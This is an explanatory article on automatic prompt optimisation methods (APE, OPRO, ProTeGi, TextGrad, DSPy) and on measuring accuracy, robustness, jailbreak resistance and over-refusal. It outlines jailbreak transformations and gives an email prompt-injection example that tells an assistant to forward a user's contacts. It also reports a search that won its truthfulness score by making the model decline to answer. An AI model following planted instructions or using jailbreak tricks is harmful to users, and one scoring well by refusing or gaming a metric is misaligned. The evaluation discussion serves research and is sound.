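# Automatic prompt optimisation for task accuracy and for adversarial robustness of language models

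## What a prompt search looks for and what counts as success

Automatic prompt optimisation is a way of improving a language model's answers without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. It changes only the text around the user's input. A program, which usually calls a language model itself, writes candidate prompts, tries them on examples and keeps those that score best. Researchers built the best-known methods, including APE, OPRO and the optimisers in the DSPy software library, to raise accuracy on tasks with known answers.

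That text has two main parts. The first is the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's input. It can be a single line, such as "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly," which Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) used in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*. The second is a set of demonstrations, which are worked input-output examples, such as a film review followed by the label "positive". People can write both by hand, but it is hard to tell from reading a prompt how well it will work.

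*Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how models apply rules with nested exceptions, reports a case in which accurate advice about a model's mistake lowered its score. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, judged 68 scenarios against a set of spacecraft eligibility rules. Under a plain instruction it got 61 right, and all seven errors were rejections of applicants whom the rules admitted. A longer instruction told the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about chains of exceptions. The score fell to 44. Wrongful rejections dropped from seven to four, but the model now also admitted 20 applicants it should have rejected, some of them with 499 flight hours where the rules required 500. The experiment tried only one improved wording, and the baseline also changed. By April the same model name scored 67 out of 68 under the plain instruction, with no announced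 update, so a prompt's score depends on the test date as well as the model.

Prompt wording does not always change accuracy this much. Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o each question in a hard science test 100 times with "Please answer" and 100 times with "I order you to answer". The wording changed accuracy on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points, in either direction, but the differences cancelled out over the whole test. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave 1,037 law school admission questions to eight reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Ku used three very different prompts: a bare question, an expert persona with a prescribed method, and a demand for one letter and nothing else. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 98.6% and 98.8%. The accuracy of a small model that got only about 57% right barely changed either,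 so a high ceiling does not fully explain the stability. A prompt search can improve accuracy only where a better wording exists, and finding out requires running the candidates.

### The objective and the loop

Most methods in the field share one objective. Let p be a prompt, x an input, y the right answer to it, and f(p, x, y) the score that the task model (the model whose prompt is under optimisation) earns on that example. With n examples, the search wants

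p* = argmax over p of (1/n) · [f(p, x₁, y₁) + … + f(p, xₙ, yₙ)]

p* is the prompt with the highest average score. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced APE, defines the objective as the expected score over all the inputs a task might produce. Nobody can compute that expectation, so a practical search uses the average over a finite set of examples. The simplest f is 1 when the output matches the right answer and 0 when it does not, so a prompt that yields 83 matches on 100 examples scores 0.83. Zhou and colleagues also tried the log probability that the model assigns to the right answer, which can distinguish between two bad prompts that would both score 0 on matches. For agents, which take many steps to finish a job, f is a reward for the outcome. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) describes recent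 optimisers as using different methods to maximise the same quantity, the expected reward under a given prompt.

The search's only measure of quality is f. If f measures correct answers, then tone, cost and safety affect which prompt wins only if they change the number of correct answers.

Most methods pursue the objective by repeating a short cycle. Chang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Prompting Methods for Large Language Models*, divide it into expanding, evaluating and selecting prompts, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes much the same thing. With the running and the scoring separated, it has five steps:

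1. Propose. A proposer model, the language model that writes new candidates, produces several prompts, often after reading earlier ones or the errors they led to.
2. Run. The task model answers a batch of examples under each candidate.
3. Score. A program compares the outputs with the known answers, or a judge grades them. A judge is a model or program that labels an output, for example as correct, harmful or a refusal.
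4. Select. The program keeps the best candidates and drops the rest.
5. Repeat, until the budget runs out or the score stops rising.

One exception is the method in *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, which derives its improved prompt from a fixed collection of past runs in a single pass, without repeated rounds of new trials.

The examples also need to be divided, because the score used to choose a prompt is a poor measure of how good that prompt is. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, for example, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) ran a three-round search on each of six question-answering datasets, with GPT-4o-mini as both task model and proposer model. Each search used 100, 200 or 300 examples, split evenly into a training set and a validation set. The proposer model revised prompts using the wrong answers from the training set,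 and the validation set was used to choose among the candidate prompts. A separate test set of 200 examples per dataset was used only to measure the chosen prompt at the end.

A separate test set is needed because, among many candidates, the one with the top validation score is likely to be somewhat good and somewhat lucky in the examples used to score it. The luck does not carry over to new examples, so choosing the top scorer does not guarantee better accuracy on them. In the experiment by Krazius and colleagues, the optimised prompts averaged between 74.0% and 74.3% on the test sets, while the starting prompts averaged 74.5%.

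Papers name these sets differently, but the important distinction is whether an example influenced the choice of prompt. Zhou and colleagues choose the winning prompt on what they call training data, whereas *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization* (2026) maximises the average score on a validation set and reports the result on a held-out test set.

### Why the search usually has no gradient

Neural networks are trained using gradients, which give the direction and rate at which the score would change if each adjustable number changed slightly. The training program uses them to adjust the numbers in the direction that improves the score. A prompt is made of tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed by tiny amounts. For example, there is no token one thousandth of the way from "list" to "explain". *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore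 treats prompt search over text as a discrete problem, in which gradients are at best an approximation.

The other obstacle is that many developers can reach a model only through a commercial interface that accepts and returns text. Zhou and colleagues give this as one reason to treat the model as a black box, and another is that computing gradients takes more resources as models grow. An optimiser then has access to the output for each prompt, but not to the internal computation that produced it.

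Gradient methods can directly tune a soft prompt, which uses a short series of vectors (lists of numbers) instead of words. The program feeds these vectors to the model where word representations would go, and the model's weights stay fixed. But the tuning requires access to the model's internals, and it doesn't produce text that a person can read and check.

Without a gradient, trying random strings is hopeless because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, almost all of them gibberish. The proposer model makes the search feasible by writing fluent, relevant instructions from the start, but it also limits the search to the sort of prompt it tends to write.

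### Four kinds of success

People use words like "reliable" and "robust" for at least four different properties of a prompted model, and they can easily mistake a good result on one for a good result on another.

The simplest measure of success is accuracy on clean inputs, which are ordinary, well-formed questions. Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions, so on a test set of 200, each question accounts for half a percentage point.

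Robustness to accidental noise is a model's ability to keep answering correctly when the input contains typos or unusual phrasing. The usual measure is the loss in accuracy, which is accuracy on clean inputs minus accuracy on noisy ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, simulated real typing errors, such as hitting a neighbouring key or swapping two letters, and added them to the questions but not the instructions. All three families of open models they tested got worse. At a typo rate of 10%, the Qwen models' scores fell from above 50 to around 45 on a reading test but barely changed on a test of inference between sentences.

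The term "adversarial prompt" can be confusing. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) use it in *PromptRobust* for their altered instructions, and they used attack algorithms to find typos and synonyms that lowered performance. But their stated purpose was to simulate errors that ordinary users make. They measured the drop in task performance, which does not show whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

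How success is counted can matter as much as the noise. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, reworded maths and general-knowledge questions about 20 times each without changing the answers. Phi-4, an open model, solved 93.4% of a set of school maths problems as originally worded, but only 38.2% when it had to answer the original and every rewording correctly. That is a severe standard, and some of the rewordings were drastic, such as breaking one question into several. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports a much smaller effect from plain paraphrase. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on 436 problems fell from 96.3% to 95.6%, and it solved 92.7% of them in all five paraphrases.

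When a model faces a jailbreak, success means that it refuses rather than helps. A jailbreak is a user input written to make a model give help it would normally refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe the usual method, which is to take a plainly harmful request and transform it, for instance by adding an order to begin the reply with "Sure, here's" or by encoding the request so that it no longer looks like ordinary text. A judge then decides whether each response gave the harmful help. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of adversarial inputs that produce the unwanted behaviour. If 100 attacks produce 12 harmful answers, the ASR is 12%. A lower ASR is safer.

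An ASR is only as reliable as the judge that scores the responses, and Chouldechova and colleagues describe these judges as often highly imperfect. A crude judge that searches for apologies would count a response as a refusal even if it apologises and then supplies the recipe. The ASR also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each attempt at a request has an independent 12% chance of success, ten attempts succeed at least once about 72% of the time, and either figure can be reported as the ASR. Not everyone accepts refusal as the right measure of safety, although most jailbreak studies equate the two.

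A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero, so ASR needs to be measured alongside the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. For example, a model that refuses 8 of 100 harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer, has an over-refusal rate of 8%. The two rates have different denominators, and neither can replace the other.

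Resistance to prompt injection is different again, because the user is not the attacker. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email, to redirect the model. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email that contains a line telling the assistant to forward the user's contacts to a stranger. The user's request is legitimate, so the right behaviour is often to write the summary and ignore the planted line. If the assistant refuses, the attacker has stopped the user from getting the summary.

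This requires two counts on the same inputs. Suppose that out of 100 such emails, the assistant obeys the planted instruction in 5, declines to process 20, and correctly summarises 75 without obeying. Its ASR is 5%, but it has served the user properly only 75% of the time. A developer who measured only ASR would prefer an assistant that refused all 100. Counting only completed summaries would also be misleading, since an assistant can write a good summary and still forward the contacts.

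The value of a polite refusal depends on the goal. On an ordinary question, with or without typos, it counts as a wrong answer. On a jailbreak it is normally a success, and on the email it stops the attacker but fails the user. An accuracy search on clean questions includes no harmful requests or planted instructions, so its score does not measure whether a prompt holds up under attack. The same loop would run just as well with a different f, however. This leaves open whether a procedure built to raise accuracy can serve the other three goals, either as a side effect or after someone changes what it scores.

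## Searching for a single instruction with APE, OPRO and written feedback

APE, OPRO, ProTeGi and TextGrad all search for the wording of one instruction, using some version of the propose, run, score and select loop. They differ mostly in what they give the proposer model before it writes a new candidate. APE gives it examples of the task. OPRO adds a list of earlier instructions and their scores. ProTeGi and TextGrad have a model write an explanation of what went wrong, and then rewrite the prompt to fix it.

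### APE: guessing the instruction from examples

Zhou and colleagues treat an instruction as a program and the task model as the computer that runs it. The proposer model tries to infer the instruction from some inputs and outputs. Given "cat → cats" and "box → boxes", a capable model can infer that the instruction was probably to write the plural, and repeated sampling produces many wordings of that instruction.

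The user first chooses how to ask the model for the instruction. In forward generation, the template describes a friend who received an instruction and five inputs and wrote an output for each. It lists the five pairs and ends with "The instruction was", which the model completes. Any model that writes from left to right can do this, but the instruction has to come last. In reverse generation, the gap can be anywhere, such as after "I instructed my friend to" and before the pairs. This suits the way people normally write, with instructions first, but it needs a model that can fill gaps in the middle of a text.

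The search then runs as follows:

1. Sample a pool of candidates, 50 by default. Zhou and colleagues tried pools of 4 to 128 and found that each increase helped less than the one before.
2. Score every candidate on a small random subset of the training examples.
3. Drop the weak candidates, score the survivors on a new subset that does not overlap with the old one, and update each survivor's average.
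4. Repeat until only a few remain, score those on the whole training set and return the best.

The growing subsets save a lot of computation, but a good prompt may be dropped early. A prompt that answers 80% of examples correctly will get six or fewer right in a sample of ten about 12% of the time.

The user also chooses whether to score instructions by execution accuracy, which is the share of matching answers, or by log probability. Zhou and colleagues compared the two scores using 250 generated instructions for each of 24 simple language tasks. Execution accuracy agreed better with accuracy on test examples, so they made it the default.

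An optional step searches for prompts similar to the best candidates by asking the proposer model to reword them while keeping their meaning. Zhou and colleagues leave it off by default because the top instruction tended to stay the same, even though the pool as a whole improved for about three rounds.

This procedure does not check whether the winning instruction describes the task. For a task of finding rhymes, one candidate instruction was to write a function that capitalises the first letter of a string. It scored 100% because the model repeated the word, and every word rhymes with itself. A candidate instruction to find a rhyme scored 55%.

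### OPRO: a list of scored attempts

APE's proposer model never learns how its candidates scored. OPRO, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, puts that information into the proposer model's input. They call this input the meta-prompt, meaning a prompt for writing prompts. It contains earlier instructions with their accuracy on the training examples, a few solved examples of the task, and a request for something better. Here is a shortened version with invented scores:

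> Below are earlier instructions with the accuracy of each, from worst to best.
>
> Instruction: Give the answer. Accuracy: 48
>
> Instruction: Read the question twice, then answer. Accuracy: 57
>
> Instruction: Write out each calculation before answering. Accuracy: 66
>
> Here is a problem from the task. Your instruction will replace [INSTRUCTION].
>
> Problem: A shop sells pens in boxes of 12. How many pens are in 7 boxes? [INSTRUCTION] Correct answer: 84
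>
> Write an instruction that differs from all of these and will score higher.

The proposer model might reply with "Write out each calculation, then check the total." The program tests that instruction on the training examples, adds it to the list with its score, and builds the next meta-prompt. By default, each step produces eight new instructions, and each meta-prompt holds the 20 best instructions so far and three randomly chosen task examples. The search stops when the proposer model can no longer improve the score or after a maximum number of steps, normally 200.

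The method relies on the proposer model's ability to identify what the high-scoring entries have in common, rather than on a rule for how to change an instruction. Yang and colleagues first showed this ability with numbers. They gave models a list of slopes and intercepts with the error of each pair, but not the formula for the error, and the models proposed new pairs that moved towards the best-fitting line.

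Yang and colleagues tried listing the instructions from worst to best, from best to worst, and in random order. Listing them from worst to best led to higher final accuracy and reached it faster. They suggest that a model's output depends more on the text nearest the end of its input, which in this order is the best instruction. Removing either the scores or the task examples made the proposals worse, but ten examples were not clearly better than three.

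Keeping only the top entries saves space and changes what the proposer model imitates. After one much better instruction appears, similar ones gradually replace the weaker entries, and a few steps later all eight proposals tend to improve together. Early lists can be poor guides, however. The sample meta-prompt in *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) lists an empty instruction with a score of 40, above "The number asked for is" at 39.

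Temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, determines how far the proposals stray from the list. At 0 or 0.5, the proposer model often repeated one instruction for tens of steps. At 1.5 or 2.0, it more often made no use of the list. Yang and colleagues chose 1.0 for the proposer model and 0 for the task model. At 0, the task model always picks its most likely next token, which removes most of the chance variation from the scores.

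OPRO generates several instructions per step because similar wordings can score very differently. On a set of school maths problems, one model scored 71.8% with "Let's think step by step" and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together", but 49.4% with "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two. The score of a single instruction is therefore an unreliable guide to whether the search is making progress. But if the total number of candidates is fixed, generating more per step leaves fewer steps in which to learn from earlier results. Among 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instructions per step, eight worked best overall.

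Finally, the user decides whether the instruction goes before the question, after it, or at the start of the model's answer. The last option suits a model that only continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions.

### ProTeGi and TextGrad: criticism in words

A score of 66 is a measure of how often an instruction fails, with no information about why. ProTeGi, the method of Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, gets an explanation by asking a model for one. It starts from a prompt that a person has written, and each step works like this:

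1. Run the current prompt on a random batch of 64 training examples and collect the errors.
2. Show a model the prompt and a group of four errors, and ask for four reasons why the prompt could have caused them.
3. For each reason, make another call that includes the prompt, the errors and the reason, and ask for an improved prompt.
4. Ask for two paraphrases of each improved prompt, using the same request as APE.
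5. Test the candidates and keep the best four as starting points for the next step.

If a batch gave 16 errors in four groups, the model would write 16 reasons, 16 edited prompts and 32 paraphrases. The edited prompts and paraphrases would make 48 candidates from a single starting prompt. ProTeGi tests a random eight of them to limit the number of evaluations. It uses beam search, which keeps several prompts at each step so that one bad early choice does not decide the whole search. Pryzant and colleagues ran the search for six steps.

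For the testing, they borrowed from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler wants to find the best of several slot machines with a limited number of pulls. Each prompt is a machine, and each pull is a test on some random examples. One well-known rule, the upper confidence bound or UCB, picks the prompt p with the highest value of

Q(p) + c · √(log t / N(p))

Q(p) is the prompt's estimated score so far, N(p) is the number of examples it has been tested on, t is the number of testing rounds so far, and c controls how strongly the rule favours prompts with few tests. Suppose t is 100 and c is 2, the value Pryzant and colleagues used. A prompt with a score of 0.80 on 50 examples gets 0.80 + 0.61 = 1.41. A prompt with a score of 0.70 on only ten examples gets 0.70 + 1.36 = 2.06, so it is tested next despite its lower score, because there is much less evidence about it. In their comparison,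 this rule and related ones all found better prompts than giving every candidate an equal number of tests.

The testing is essential because the criticism can be bad. In a task that involved detecting jailbreak attempts, the starting prompt failed to flag a message that asked for common child grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project. The model criticised the prompt for focusing too narrowly on jailbreak attacks. The resulting edit replaced jailbreak detection with a different task, deciding whether a message was about child grooming.

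*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended written feedback to systems with many connected parts. In the simplest case, the task model answers a question and an evaluator compares the answer with the correct one. A model then uses the evaluation to explain how the answer should change. Another call uses the prompt, the answer and that explanation to work out how the prompt should change, and a last call rewrites the prompt. In a longer chain of model calls, the criticism passes backwards from the final output to each earlier part, adding at most one extra call per link.

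In its prompt experiments, TextGrad used GPT-4o to write the feedback and improve the prompt of a cheaper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each of the 12 iterations used three training examples, and the program joined the criticisms of all three before rewriting the prompt. It then tested the new prompt on a validation set and kept it only if the score had risen. TextGrad therefore keeps one prompt at a time, while ProTeGi keeps four. The user can add constraints in plain language, such as a fixed format for the last line of an answer, and can show the rewriting model earlier versions of the prompt.

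The same machinery can also edit other kinds of text, including computer code and written descriptions of molecules.

### What "gradient" means here

Both methods call their written criticism a gradient. In ordinary training, a model has a list of numbers θ and a loss L(θ), which measures its error. Gradient descent makes the update

θ_new = θ − α · ∇L(θ)

where ∇L(θ) is the gradient and α is the step size. If the loss changes smoothly and the gradient is not zero, a small enough step is certain to reduce it. The chain rule of calculus gives the exact gradient even when the calculation passes through many layers.

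Written feedback replaces the gradient ∇L(θ) with a criticism and the subtraction with a rewrite. The criticism has no numerical size, and following it isn't guaranteed to help. There is also no step size α, and Pryzant and colleagues let the model decide how much to edit. They describe an edit in the "opposite semantic direction of the gradient", meaning one that should fix the flaw that the criticism describes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that they use "gradient" as a metaphor.

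In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the gradient metaphor predicts how prompt optimisation behaves. They optimised prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, on hard science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with made-up operators. In some runs they deliberately gave the feedback process wrong answers, which should have ruined the result if the feedback worked like real gradients. They found no significant drop in test accuracy on any of the three tasks.

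They also went through the same 30 training examples ten times. Accuracy on those examples was about the same after ten passes as after one, whereas gradient descent on such a small set would normally memorise it. Separate criticism and editing calls did significantly better than a single request for a better prompt only on the liar puzzles, and only when the search adopted every new prompt without a validation check.

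The evidence for these findings is strongest for searches without a validation check, which Melcer and colleagues ran 30 times for each setting. They ran searches with a check only five times, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. They suggest that feedback mostly adds general advice, such as to reason in steps or to keep answers short enough to finish, and seldom adds a lesson from a particular question. That would explain why wrong answers did so little harm.

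One of the best prompts for the liar puzzles came from a false criticism. In this run, a model judged the answers without seeing the correct ones. It wrote that a puzzle had a definite answer for all three characters, although one character's honesty was impossible to determine. The feedback generalised this to all such puzzles, and the new prompt told the task model never to accept "unknown" too early. The general claim is false, but the prompt raised accuracy because when the task model answered "unknown", it had usually stopped before solving the puzzle.

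*TextualVerifier* (2025) tries to make the criticism itself more reliable by adding a check that is not built into TextGrad. It splits the reasoning into steps, generates alternative versions and takes a majority vote. Better reasoning may well help on average, but in the liar puzzles a correct criticism would probably have produced a lower-scoring prompt. When Melcer and colleagues supplied the right answers, the feedback had to allow for "unknown", and the resulting milder instructions worked less well.

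### What each proposer model sees

| Method | What the proposer model reads | How the search chooses | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| APE | Input-output pairs | Tests on growing subsets, then the best on the full training set | Execution accuracy |
| OPRO | Up to 20 past instructions with scores, and three solved examples | Highest training accuracy | Training accuracy |
| ProTeGi | The current prompt, some of its errors and a reason for them | The best four at each step | F1 |
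| TextGrad | The current prompt and criticism of its answers | Keeps a rewrite if the validation score rises | Set by the user; accuracy in the prompt experiments |

OPRO's proposer model receives an instruction's score, such as 66, but not which questions the task model got wrong or what it answered. *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (2023), which introduced a feedback method called PE2, describes this as using accuracy to guide the search indirectly. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (2024) gives templates for both OPRO and PE2. The OPRO template has the model analyse past prompts and their scores, while the PE2 template gives it wrong predictions beside the right answers and has it explain why the prompt led to those errors.

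The evidence is mixed on whether a proposer model does better when its prompt includes errors. Yang and colleagues filled OPRO's meta-prompt with questions that earlier instructions had got wrong, and got about the same results as with random questions. They concluded that the proposer model could not identify the cause from the errors alone. This supports asking for the cause separately, as ProTeGi does. However, Melcer and colleagues, using a much newer model, found little benefit from the separate explanation in most of their tests.

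They also tried giving the proposer model no task data. Asking it to rephrase the prompt without changing its meaning did not help. Asking it to improve the prompt's quality raised accuracy on the science questions and the arithmetic, but not on the liar puzzles. Feedback from examples did better than this request on the arithmetic, and also on the puzzles when there was no validation check. Some of the gain from a prompt search can therefore come from the proposer model's existing ability to write prompts. A fair test of a feedback method should compare it with a plain request for a better prompt.

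### The cost of a search

Most of the cost comes from testing candidates. If a search runs for T steps, produces C candidates at each step and scores each of them on N examples, it makes

scoring calls = T × C × N

calls to the task model. For school maths problems, Yang and colleagues used 200 steps, eight candidates per step and a fixed 3.5% of the 7,473 training problems, or about 261. That comes to 200 × 8 × 261 = 417,600 scoring calls if the search runs to the end and scores every proposal. Writing the proposals takes only 200 × 8 = 1,600 calls, less than half a per cent of the total.

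A user can reduce any of the three numbers. Stopping OPRO after ten steps would cut the scoring calls to 20,880. In one OPRO run, the search found an instruction with 78.2% training accuracy at step 6 but didn't find one with 80.2% until step 107.

APE's filter tests weak candidates on fewer examples. Suppose it tests 50 candidates on 10 examples each, the best 20 on 20 more examples, and the best five on another 70. That takes 500 + 400 + 350 = 1,250 calls, compared with 5,000 for testing all 50 candidates on all 100 examples.

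ProTeGi has at most 4 × 8 = 32 candidates at each step. With an average of 50 tests per candidate, the most used in its main experiments, six steps need up to 9,600 scoring calls. Finding the errors to criticise takes up to 6 × 4 × 64 = 1,536 more. TextGrad produces one candidate per iteration, so 12 iterations with a validation set of 100 take 1,200 scoring calls, plus 36 for the training examples and a smaller number for the feedback.

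The number of steps worth running probably depends on the proposer model. Yang and colleagues compared OPRO with generating 50 instructions at once, and on the maths problems none of the 50 beat the starting instruction. Melcer and colleagues found that their searches stopped improving early. They suggest that recent models write a fairly complex prompt at the first attempt, whereas older models made smaller changes at each step. If so, OPRO's default of 200 steps is excessive for current models, although the two experiments also used different methods and tasks.

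The cost of a search depends on the length of its calls as well as their number. The task model rereads the whole instruction for every example, so a long candidate costs more to test. When Zhou and colleagues compared eight proposer models, the small ones cost more overall despite their lower price, because they wrote longer instructions. Repeated searches also add up. Melcer and colleagues put the cost of their experiments, which included many hundreds of searches, at about $42,500.

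### What the default scores leave out

Accuracy is the usual objective for APE, OPRO and TextGrad. ProTeGi's default is F1, which suits tasks where a model must pick out one kind of item:

F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of items the model flags correctly, FP the number it flags wrongly, and FN the number it misses. A detector that catches 40 of 50 attacks and wrongly flags 10 harmless messages has an F1 of 80 / (80 + 10 + 10) = 0.80.

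None of these objectives measures how the task model behaves under attack. Written feedback does not address this either, because it covers errors on the task examples, such as wrong sums, rather than failed refusals.

ProTeGi's jailbreak task comes closest to an exception. People had labelled 452 messages in several languages as attacks or not, and the task model had to classify each one with a yes or no. F1 therefore measured how well the prompt detected attacks. A model could label every message correctly and still help with the same requests if it received them directly.

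Zhou and colleagues tried a different score with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. APE chose among 200 candidate instructions, using automatic judges to rate whether answers were true and whether they were informative. When the score measured only truth, the search favoured instructions that let the model decline to answer. One of them banned questions about religion, politics and personal opinion. With that instruction, 95% of answers to the test questions were judged true, since "No comment" is not false, but only 17% were both true and informative.

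## Optimising a multi-step program with DSPy

Many systems call a language model several times before they produce an answer. For example, a question-answering system might use a model to write a search query, retrieve passages with that query, and then use a model to answer from those passages. Each call has its own prompt, but the developer usually has correct examples only of the final answer, and none of the search queries that would be needed to score the first prompt directly.

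*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a Python library for writing multi-step programs and optimising all their prompts together. The developer specifies the inputs and outputs of each step, writes a function that scores the final output, and picks an optimiser, which fills in the prompts. The library contains about a dozen optimisers, including BootstrapFewShot, MIPROv2 and GEPA, which search in very different ways.

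### Signatures, modules and a small program

A signature declares what a step takes in and what it returns. For example, "question -> answer" is a complete signature. DSPy uses the field names to build the prompt, so "english_document -> french_translation" produces a request for a translation. A signature can also include an instruction, which is the text that an instruction optimiser rewrites.

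Each module carries out a signature in its own way. The basic module, Predict, stores the signature and a list of demonstrations, which starts empty. When the program calls Predict, it builds a prompt, sends it to the model and splits the reply into the output fields. The ChainOfThought module adds a reasoning field before the answer. A developer can swap one module for the other without changing the signature.

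The following program searches and then answers. It is a shorter version of one by Khattab and colleagues that searches twice.

```python
class SearchThenAnswer(dspy.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        self.write_query = dspy.ChainOfThought("question -> search_query")
        self.write_answer = dspy.ChainOfThought("context, question -> answer")

    def forward(self, question):
        query = self.write_query(question=question).search_query
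        passages = search(query, k=3)
        result = self.write_answer(context=passages, question=question)
        return dspy.Prediction(context=passages, answer=result.answer)
```

The developer supplies `search`, an ordinary function that returns three passages. Only `write_query` and `write_answer` call a model, so the program has two prompts to optimise.

Suppose one prompt writes a search query and a second prompt answers the question from the passages found. If the question is which river flows through the city where Marie Curie was born, the query "river in Warsaw" should find a passage that names the Vistula. The query "Marie Curie river" may find three passages about radioactivity, and then the answer is likely to be wrong even if the second prompt is excellent. The optimiser gets only the final score and has to work out which part of which prompt affected it. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan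 and colleagues (2024) call this the credit assignment problem in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*.

### The metric and compilation

DSPy's word for the scoring function is "metric". It takes a training example and the program's output, and returns a number or a true-or-false value. A simple one checks whether two answers match:

```python
def same_answer(example, pred, trace=None):
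    expected = example.answer.strip().lower()
    return pred.answer.strip().lower() == expected
```

A metric can check more than whether the answer is correct. One example from Khattab and colleagues also requires the answer to appear in one of the retrieved passages. The program then gets no credit for a correct answer that the model learned in training but the search did not find.

To compile a program, the developer gives an optimiser the program, a training set and the metric. The optimiser returns a copy of the program with its prompts filled in and leaves the original unchanged. As with a single prompt, the objective is the highest average score, but the search now covers two prompts at once. The training examples need only questions and final answers, or only questions if the metric can judge an output without a reference answer.

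Khattab and colleagues describe compilation as having up to three stages. The optimiser first generates candidate instructions or demonstrations for each module, then chooses among them. It can then change the program's structure, for instance by running several compiled versions and taking a majority vote. The developer can save the result as a plain text file and read what the optimiser wrote. A few optimisers adjust the model's weights instead of its prompts. Older tutorials call optimisers "teleprompters".

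### BootstrapFewShot

BootstrapFewShot leaves the instructions alone and adds demonstrations, which it collects from the program's own successful runs. DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family*, a guide to this group of optimisers, describes the procedure:

1. Make a copy of the program to act as the teacher, with up to 16 labelled training examples in its prompts. The developer can supply a different teacher, such as the same program with a stronger model.
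2. Run the teacher on a training question, after removing that question from its demonstrations so that it cannot copy the answer.
3. Score the output with the metric. If it passes, keep the trace, which is the record of what went into and came out of each step.
4. Turn each step of the trace into a demonstration for that step's prompt.
5. Use up to four of these demonstrations in each prompt, and fill the remaining places, up to a total of 16, with labelled examples from the training set.

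A successful run on the Marie Curie question would produce two demonstrations. The first prompt would get the question paired with the query "river in Warsaw", and the second would get the passages and question paired with "Vistula". The optimiser would find an example of a good query even though the training set contained none.

This assumes that a correct final answer came from good intermediate steps. But a model that already knows Warsaw is on the Vistula could write the useless query "Marie Curie river", ignore the passages and still answer correctly. With `same_answer` as the metric, that query would become a demonstration. The stricter metric, which requires the answer to appear in a passage, would reject the run unless a passage happened to mention the Vistula.

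Khattab and colleagues saw a harmless case of this on school maths problems. They compiled a program that had no field for reasoning, using a metric that checked only the last number in the output. In the resulting demonstrations, they found that the model had written its working in the answer field. These answers still passed the metric, and including the working helped the model get the right answer.

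An unreliable metric can also accept bad runs. Suppose the teacher answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge passes all 30 along with 10% of the 70 wrong answers. The optimiser then has 37 runs to choose from, seven of them wrong. If it picks four at random as demonstrations, there is a better than even chance that at least one has a wrong answer.

The selected demonstrations also depend on which training examples come first. BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch reduces this dependence by building several versions of the program, 16 by default, from reshuffled training sets. It tests them on a validation set and returns the best. The comparison includes a version with no demonstrations, which shows whether adding them helps.

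### MIPROv2

A demonstration can show a good query, but some tasks need a rule that is easier to state in an instruction than to show by example. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues designed MIPRO to optimise instructions and demonstrations together. DSPy includes a later version, MIPROv2, which works in three stages.

MIPRO begins by running the program to collect several sets of demonstrations for each prompt, as BootstrapFewShot does. Next, a proposer model writes several instructions for each prompt. To make the instructions relevant, MIPRO can give the proposer a summary of the training data, a summary of the program's code, and examples of successful runs. For the small search program, the data summary might show that most questions combine two facts, and the code summary would show that the first step's output goes to a search engine. The signature "question -> search_query" contains neither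 piece of information.

In the last stage, the optimiser chooses an instruction and a set of demonstrations for each of the two prompts. With ten candidates for each of these four choices, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations. Testing all of them on 200 examples would take two million runs of the program.

MIPRO avoids most of those runs by using a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that estimates which combinations are likely to score well. It uses a method called the tree-structured Parzen estimator, which divides past trials into a high-scoring group and the rest. For a choice x, such as a particular query instruction, it compares

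l(x) / g(x)

where l(x) is how often x appears in the high-scoring group and g(x) is how often it appears in the rest. Suppose there have been 40 trials, with the best ten in the high-scoring group. Instruction A appears in six of those ten and in six of the other 30, so its ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. Instruction B appears in one of the ten and nine of the 30, for a ratio of about 0.33. The next trial is then more likely to use A. In practice the estimator adjusts these frequencies so that it does not rule out a choice after one unlucky trial. The version in MIPRO also models choices jointly, because a query instruction may work well only with certain answer instructions.

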